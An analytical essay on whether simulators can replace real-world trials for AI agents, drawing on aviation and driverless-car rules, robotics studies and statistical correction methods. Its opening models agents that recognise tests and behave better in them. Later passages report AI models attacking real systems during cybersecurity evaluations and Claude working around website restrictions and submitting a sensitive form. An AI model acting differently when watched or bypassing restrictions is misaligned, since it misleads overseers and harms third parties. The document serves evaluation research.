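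The size of the error depends on how often the agent recognises tests and how much that changes its behaviour. Let a be the share of test cases that the agent takes for a test, and b the share of real cases that it wrongly takes for one. If its success rate is p₁ when it believes it is in a test and p₀ when it doesn't, and the cases are otherwise the same, then:

test score − real success rate = (a − b) × (p₁ − p₀)

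For example, an agent might suspect a test in 60% of test cases and 10% of real ones. If it follows the shop's policy 95% of the time when it suspects a test and 85% of the time otherwise, its test score would be five percentage points too high. This error disappears if the agent can't tell tests from real work or behaves the same way in both.

The second factor probably varies with what the test measures. Knowing that a bug report comes from a benchmark doesn't help an agent fix the bug, unless it remembers the answer. But an agent that suspects a test could easily take more care to ask for confirmation before issuing a refund. Scores for following rules may therefore be more vulnerable than scores for solving problems.

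Agents can also mistake reality for a test. In a series of cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that some of them then attacked real systems.

Anthropic used these incidents for a small experiment on recognition. It edited a transcript involving its model Claude Mythos 5 to make it clearer that the setting was not simulated. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions, so the difference between p₁ and p₀ may have been small in this case. But the experiment covered only one model on a cyberattack exercise, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The result is weak evidence about whether an agent treats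 a simulated shopper with more care than a real one.

The experiment is useful because it kept the task the same while changing the signs of a test. Comparing conversations in which an agent mentions being tested with those in which it doesn't would be less informative, because the tasks that look most artificial may also be the easiest, and an agent can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Nearly every human candidate knows when they are being examined, so this awareness need not change their ranking. But agents may differ in how readily they recognise a simulator, which could change their ranking as well as their scores. A company can reduce the problem by mixing test cases into ordinary work, as Rethans and colleagues did, provided that refunds issued in the test cases can't reach real bank accounts.

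### The case against testing in the real world

Live tests avoid many of these problems but can harm people who never agreed to take part. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. For example, it submitted a sensitive form when it should not have and worked around restrictions to reach data. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, and it notified the agencies. The company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

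Some of these cases came from internal use rather than tests, so they also illustrate what an agent may do once a company deploys it. A simulated website would have recorded the same attempt to submit a form without sending the form to anyone, so it is a better place to look for such behaviour first. It can't fully replace supervised use, because its designers have to anticipate which forms and restrictions an agent will encounter.

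Live tests are also slow. Each shop in Project Vend took months to produce a single history of events, whereas a developer can run five simulated years in parallel. By the time a long live trial ends, the model's developer may have replaced it, as Anthropic did during its own trial.

Repeating a live test is harder still, because the people in it change. Anthropic's staff lost interest in tricking Claudius, so a later version of the agent faced easier customers. METR's developers became so used to AI that fewer of them would work without it. If one agent exploits a weakness in a website, the owner might fix it before a second agent is tested there. In each case, a difference between two results could come from the agent or from the changed conditions.

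Andon Labs is trying to combine the two approaches. In a talk, *Vending-Bench* (2026), its co-founder Petersson explained how the operating histories of its real cafes, stores and radio stations can become repeatable tests. Developers can give any number of agents the same situation that arose in a real shop, including situations no designer would have invented. The record is reliable only until the new agent does something different. For example, Claudius's messages about the onions could test whether another agent would refuse the contract, but they don't show how the engineer would have responded to a refusal, so a simulated engineer would have to take over from there.

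## What must be shown before a simulator can replace a practical examination?

Regulators in two fields already let simulation count towards official decisions. Airline pilots can take required checks in a simulator, and the manufacturer of a driverless car can submit simulated drives as part of its evidence. In both fields, someone first has to show how well the simulator matches real flying or driving. The regulators' rules are a practical guide to the last inference in Kane's chain, from evidence to a decision.

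### Flight simulators and pilot checks

Until 1980, American airlines could use simulators to supplement training and testing in an aircraft, but not to replace it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) changed this because simulators had improved. According to the FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006), airlines may use simulators for up to 100% of the required training, testing and checking, depending on the simulator's qualification level.

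Qualifying a flight simulator starts with measurements from the real aircraft. The rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *FSTD objective data requirements* calls for the manufacturer's flight-test data, plus relevant later data if changes to the aircraft affect how it flies. Under the provisions on OMB.report, other organisations may supply flight-test data if they follow proper test methods, and the regulator decides whether to accept predicted or simulated data and can require more test flights.

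In a typical objective test, engineers give the simulator the same control inputs as in a test flight and check that its response stays within a set tolerance of the aircraft's recorded response. Pilots also fly the simulator and judge how it handles. The FAA's copy of the rules includes a table of tasks for each simulator level, so a simulator can qualify for some manoeuvres and not for others. Operators must repeat some of the tests to keep the qualification.

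In a flight simulator test, an examiner still judges the pilot, so the simulator replaces only the aircraft. In τ-bench, the simulator must also replace a customer. Aviation is therefore a strong precedent for simulating machines in an examination, but a much weaker one for simulating people.

### The 2026 rules on automated driving

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and that manufacturers must provide evidence from simulation, test tracks and real-world trials. Manufacturers must also have an audited safety management system and monitor their vehicles after launch.

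The forum adopted two versions of the rules. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation is binding in countries that apply it, including Japan and the members of the European Union. The Global Technical Regulation is a template that the United States, China and others can write into their own law. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but the binding version is taking longer. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

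Both versions rely on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft guidance and interpretation document* (2026) note that the rules depend more on this argument, safety management and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass marks. Regulators audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, and can run their own tests to confirm its claims. A European Commission proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026), would allow these tests to be virtual if they stay within what the simulator can do.

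The simulator itself needs evidence too. In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, London lists what manufacturers must document, including the simulator's scope, assumptions, sources of uncertainty and estimated errors. They must also explain any differences between simulated and real results. The rules set no minimum level of realism, but the simulator's quality must be in proportion to the risk. London is enthusiastic about the rules, but he works for a company that sells driving simulators.

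The European Union's rules for automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, require a manufacturer to estimate the uncertainty in a model's input data, parameters and assumptions, for example by comparing different ways of modelling the same thing. The manufacturer must record this in a "simulation handbook", and the authority may audit the handbook or run physical tests. After launch, annual reports must show that safety on the road is consistent with the earlier assessment.

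A separate UN regulation on driver-assistance systems, also on EUR-Lex, shows one way to combine physical tests with simulation. The authority performs or witnesses the physical tests, and the manufacturer must demonstrate each listed requirement on a track or public road unless the rules assign it to an audit. With the authority's agreement, the manufacturer can use simulation to cover variations of a test. In a basic physical test, a car gets two attempts, plus a third if it fails one, and must succeed twice. A system with an 80% chance of success on each run would pass about 90% of the time, so this rule alone can't establish that a system is dependable. The authority may require more runs, and the manufacturer must also supply other evidence.

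*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) reviews five approaches to assessing model credibility and finds that they rely largely on what suppliers report about their own models, with few ways to verify it. They also assess models one at a time, although a vehicle simulation combines many, and real measurements of the whole system are often unavailable for comparison. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns that even small errors in a model can significantly affect the results. The UN's experts are working on a second phase. In documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan raises concerns about the reproducibility of systems in which a single AI model does all the driving.

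### Robots tested in both worlds

Roboticists have compared simulation with reality more directly than most researchers who test AI agents. They can run several policies (programs that turn camera images into a robot's movements) on the same tasks in a simulator and on a physical robot.

In *WorldComposer* (2026), success rates for four policies on three tasks correlated at 0.91 between the simulator and the practical examination. *PolaRiS* (2025) also reports a strong correlation across six matched environments at two institutions. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) tested four policies on four tasks, from 20 starting arrangements per task, and again found strong correlations, though scores were slightly higher in the simulator. That comparison included partly trained versions of the policies, which probably made a high correlation easier to obtain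 because they differ so much from fully trained ones.

A high correlation can hide two kinds of error. If a simulator adds 15 points to every policy's score, the correlation is still perfect. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of surgical robots, therefore also measures the mean bias error, which is the average of the simulated success rate minus the real one. A simulator may also put policies in the wrong order, and *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out that a rank correlation ignores how much such a mistake matters. Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) accounts for this. *SimFoundry* (2026) explains that MMRV takes, for each policy, the largest real difference in performance between it and any policy the simulator ranks wrongly relative to it, then averages these differences over all the policies.

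Here is an invented example with three policies:

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real success rate | 80% | 70% | 40% | |
| First simulator | 75% | 85% | 50% | 6.7 points |
| Second simulator | 85% | 50% | 60% | 20 points |

Each simulator swaps one pair of neighbours, so both have a rank correlation of 0.5 with reality. But a buyer who trusted the first simulator would lose ten points by choosing B over A, while a buyer who trusted the second could lose 30 when choosing between B and C.

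Agreement between simulated and real results also depends on what researchers measure. *MANIGUARD* (2026) compared three policies in four matched settings, giving twelve pairs of results. Simulated and real values correlated at 0.91 for completing the task and 0.88 for completing it safely, but at only 0.09 for the rate of safety violations, such as knocking an object over. If the twelve pairs were independent, the 95% interval for the violation correlation would be about −0.5 to 0.6. The simulator may therefore partly predict violations, but these results give a buyer no good reason to rely on it for that purpose. A refund simulator could likewise predict how many requests an agent completes but not how often the agent breaks the shop's policy.

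Matched trials are hard to arrange even for robots. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) built simulated scenes from existing videos, so a proper check required physically recreating the original objects, textures and camera positions. The paper did this for one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded in both simulation and reality, and one failed in both. This result is encouraging but provides little evidence about policies of similar ability.

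### Why people are harder to validate than machines

An aircraft's response to its controls depends on quantities that engineers can measure, and two aircraft of the same type respond in nearly the same way. Engineers can repeat a manoeuvre, compare the recordings and decide how large an error is acceptable. If the simulator climbs too quickly, they can look for the cause in its model of lift or thrust.

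Customers don't follow known equations. A person can't have the same conversation twice without remembering the first, and what she says depends on what the agent has just said, so recordings with earlier agents don't show how she would respond to a new one. The τ-bench trials with human customers showed that different groups behave differently. There is also no obvious tolerance for a simulator's error, so Zhou and colleagues had to use the disagreement between groups of people as their baseline.

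The contrast is a matter of degree. Whether a robot grasps an object can depend on friction or lighting, and repeated real trials from the same starting position can end differently. Driving simulators also have to include human drivers and pedestrians, which is one reason to keep road tests. But a physical simulator that works for one robot arm in March will probably work for an identical arm in June, whereas a simulator of customers may be out of date within weeks if real customers learn how to persuade an agent to give them a discount.

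### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

Even an inaccurate simulator can make real trials more informative. Suppose a shop's agent handles 200 real requests, chosen at random, and succeeds on 70% of them. It succeeds on 84% of simulated versions of the same requests, and on 80% of thousands of other simulated requests of the same kind. In the simulator, then, the 200 requests were somewhat easier than average, so 70% is probably a slight overestimate of the agent's real success rate.

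Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, make this adjustment with a standard statistical method called control variates:

estimate = average of (F − βG) over the paired cases + β × average of G over the other simulated cases

F is the real score on a case, G is the simulated score, and β is a weight that depends on how closely F and G are related. With β = 0.5, the shop's estimate is 70 − 0.5 × (84 − 80), or 68%. The simulator's 14-point overestimate doesn't affect this result, because the calculation uses only the difference between the simulator's two averages.

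With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is:

Var(F)/n × [1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)]

Here n is the number of paired cases, k is the number of additional simulated cases and ρ is the correlation between real and simulated scores. If k is so large that the simulated average is known precisely, the bracket shrinks to 1 − ρ², and n real trials are worth n/(1 − ρ²). For 200 real trials with a 70% success rate, this gives:

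| Correlation | Worth with 2,000 extra simulated cases | Worth with a precisely known simulated average | 95% margin of error in the last case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 real trials | 200 real trials | ±6.4 points |
| 0.5 | 259 | 267 | ±5.5 points |
| 0.7 | 361 | 392 | ±4.5 points |
| 0.9 | 759 | About 1,050 | ±2.8 points |

Simulation saves few real trials unless the correlation is high. Unlimited simulation saves the shop only 67 real trials at a correlation of 0.5, compared with about 850 at 0.9.

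This correlation is across cases for one agent, whereas most of the robotics studies report correlations across policies. A simulator could rank ten agents perfectly and still fail to predict which requests each agent will fail. In the psychiatric trial by Schmidgall and colleagues, full simulation identified the better model, but at the scenario-level correlation of 0.09, adding simulation to 200 real comparisons would be only as informative as about 202 real comparisons alone.

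Luck limits the correlation too. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every request, nothing about a request predicts whether it will fail, and even a perfect simulator can't help. If it always fails the same 10%, a perfect simulator can predict every result. For real results scored as pass or fail, the highest possible correlation is:

√[(pass^2 − (pass^1)²) / (pass^1 × (1 − pass^1))]

In five runs on 50 desktop tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded and failed on nearly the same tasks each time, which implies a ceiling of about 0.96. To get near that ceiling, testers have to run each simulated case many times and average the results.

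### What happened with a robot arm

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested a related method, prediction-powered inference, in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. Its basic form adds the average simulated score to the average gap between real and simulated scores in the paired cases, which is the same as setting β to 1. The shop's estimate would then be 80 + (70 − 84), or 66%.

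The researchers had trained a robot arm to put a tomato on a plate and wanted to know how well it would handle other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They combined real and simulated results for 60 objects with simulated results for up to 700 more. Real and simulated scores correlated at 0.72. The confidence interval for the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16, and the method needed over 25% fewer real trials.

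The control-variate formula would have predicted a saving of nearly half. Badithela and colleagues saved less, partly because they used intervals that remain valid in small samples. They warn that control variates can produce intervals that are too narrow when there are few real trials, and they saw signs of this in a test where a second simulator stood in for reality.

For a second policy, tested with objects in four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the method saved over 20% of real trials. But when the researchers left out the most difficult position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulator had apparently predicted little more than that one position was harder than the others. A shop therefore can't rely on a correlation from someone else's test, or even from its own test of a different mix of requests.

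### When the correction stops working

These methods assume that the paired cases and the additional simulated ones are random samples of the work the agent will do. If the shop tests the agent with real customers only on easy requests, the correction will be right for those requests but may be wrong for the rest. The real scores must also be correct, because any errors in the refund checker would carry over into the final estimate.

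Real cases are hard to pair with simulated ones because the shop can't know everything a customer wanted. It could reconstruct each request from the conversation, but a customer who gave up early would leave little to work from. Luo and colleagues allow a looser match, which pairs a real case with the average simulated score for its category. A shop could compare each real exchange request with the simulator's average score for exchange requests, though the correlation would be lower.

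The gap between simulation and reality may change with a new model version, much as the automatic judge of freelance projects was accurate overall for older models but scored newer ones too high. Luo and colleagues show how an earlier version's results can replace the simulated scores, but the tester still needs some real results from the current version to pair them with.

A change in users can be just as damaging. Suppose a simulator overstates an agent's success by 4 points with younger customers and 16 points with older ones. If a fifth of the customers are older, the average overestimate is 6.4 points. If half are older, the average rises to 10 points, and a shop that still subtracts 6.4 from the simulator's score will get an estimate 3.6 points too high. The shop can adjust for the new mix if it has enough real trials with each group, but not for a group it has never tested.

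Both methods estimate averages. Luo and colleagues stress that rare, severe failures need separate testing.

### The evidence needed for each decision

| Decision | What the simulator has to get right | Evidence from people or real work |
|---|---|---|
| Has a new version become worse? | Known failures, repeatably | Occasional checks that failures in the simulator also occur in use |
| Which agent is better? | The order of similar agents | Results for several similar agents in both settings |
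| Is this agent too weak to try? | Agents that fail would also fail at work | Supervised trials of a few agents that failed |
| Can this agent work unsupervised? | Success rates and serious errors for each group of users | A supervised trial judged by people, then monitoring |

A simulator needs the least realism for catching regressions, which are things a new version does worse than the old one. If an agent used to ask Mei Davis, a simulated customer, for confirmation and no longer does, the developer has something to investigate even if no real customer talks like her. A false alarm takes up some of an engineer's time. The developer needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears in 10% of conversations. A clean result shows only that the failures the test covers haven't returned.

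Simulators are attractive for comparing agents because real trials are expensive. A shop would need about 1,090 real customers per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one that succeeds 80% of the time and one that succeeds 75%. But the simulator must correctly rank agents as similar as those on the shortlist, in the scaffold the shop will use. Separating a 2026 model from a 2023 one isn't enough. A reasonable check is to test three or four close competitors with real people on a smaller set of tasks and calculate the rank violation as well as the correlation.

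Screening requires different evidence, because the more serious mistake is to reject a good agent. Nobody will discover such mistakes if agents that fail the simulator are never tried again. The studies of licensed doctors had the same problem, known as range restriction. A company should first remove impossible tasks and simulated customers that ignore their instructions. It can then avoid range restriction by occasionally giving a rejected agent a supervised trial on low-risk work. The pass mark can then be lenient, since agents that pass will still be tested with people.

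Authorising unsupervised work is the most demanding use because the absolute level of performance matters. If an agent makes no serious errors in 200 independent real trials, its true error rate could still be as high as 1.5% (the upper 95% confidence limit). In a shop with 10,000 requests a month, that rate would mean 150 serious errors a month. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without a serious error. Simulation can cover a larger number of dangerous situations, but its results can be treated as an estimate of the real error rate only if it has been shown to predict serious errors. *MANIGUARD* is a reminder that predicting success doesn't guarantee this.

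Low-risk work needs less evidence, so a shop could reasonably let a refund agent start after a short supervised trial, with a cap on how much it can refund. At any level of risk, a new model, tool or group of customers should lead to new paired trials, much as a change in how an aircraft flies can require new data for its simulator.

### Could the human-judged trials stop altogether?

The case for full replacement is strongest when the work already takes place entirely in software. For example, a company might use an agent to copy figures from suppliers' invoices into a database every night. It can test the agent on a copy of the real database, using thousands of past invoices whose correct entries it already knows. The test doesn't have to simulate any people, and it differs from the job mainly in using old invoices instead of new ones, so a human examiner watching the agent would add little.

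Supporters can also point out that the practical examination is itself a poor standard in many fields. The physiotherapists' assessments with single real patients may have been an example. A small trial with people can be so imprecise that a company would make better decisions using a large simulation with a modest bias. And when developers release new models every few months, the company may have stopped using a model by the time a thorough human trial of it ends.

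There are reasons to keep human-judged trials even if they aren't better examinations. Without some real results, nobody can measure the simulator's bias or notice a change in it. Developers also train agents in simulators, so an agent may learn habits that score well in simulation but annoy real customers. Some surprises come only from people, such as the request to buy onions in advance.

Airlines can examine pilots entirely in simulators because manufacturers still fly the real aircraft and record what it does. For a shop, the closest equivalent is having staff read and grade a random sample of the agent's real conversations. If the agent normally succeeds 70% of the time, grading 200 conversations a month would give the shop an 80% chance of detecting a fall of nine percentage points that month. Detecting a fall half that size would take about four times as many conversations.
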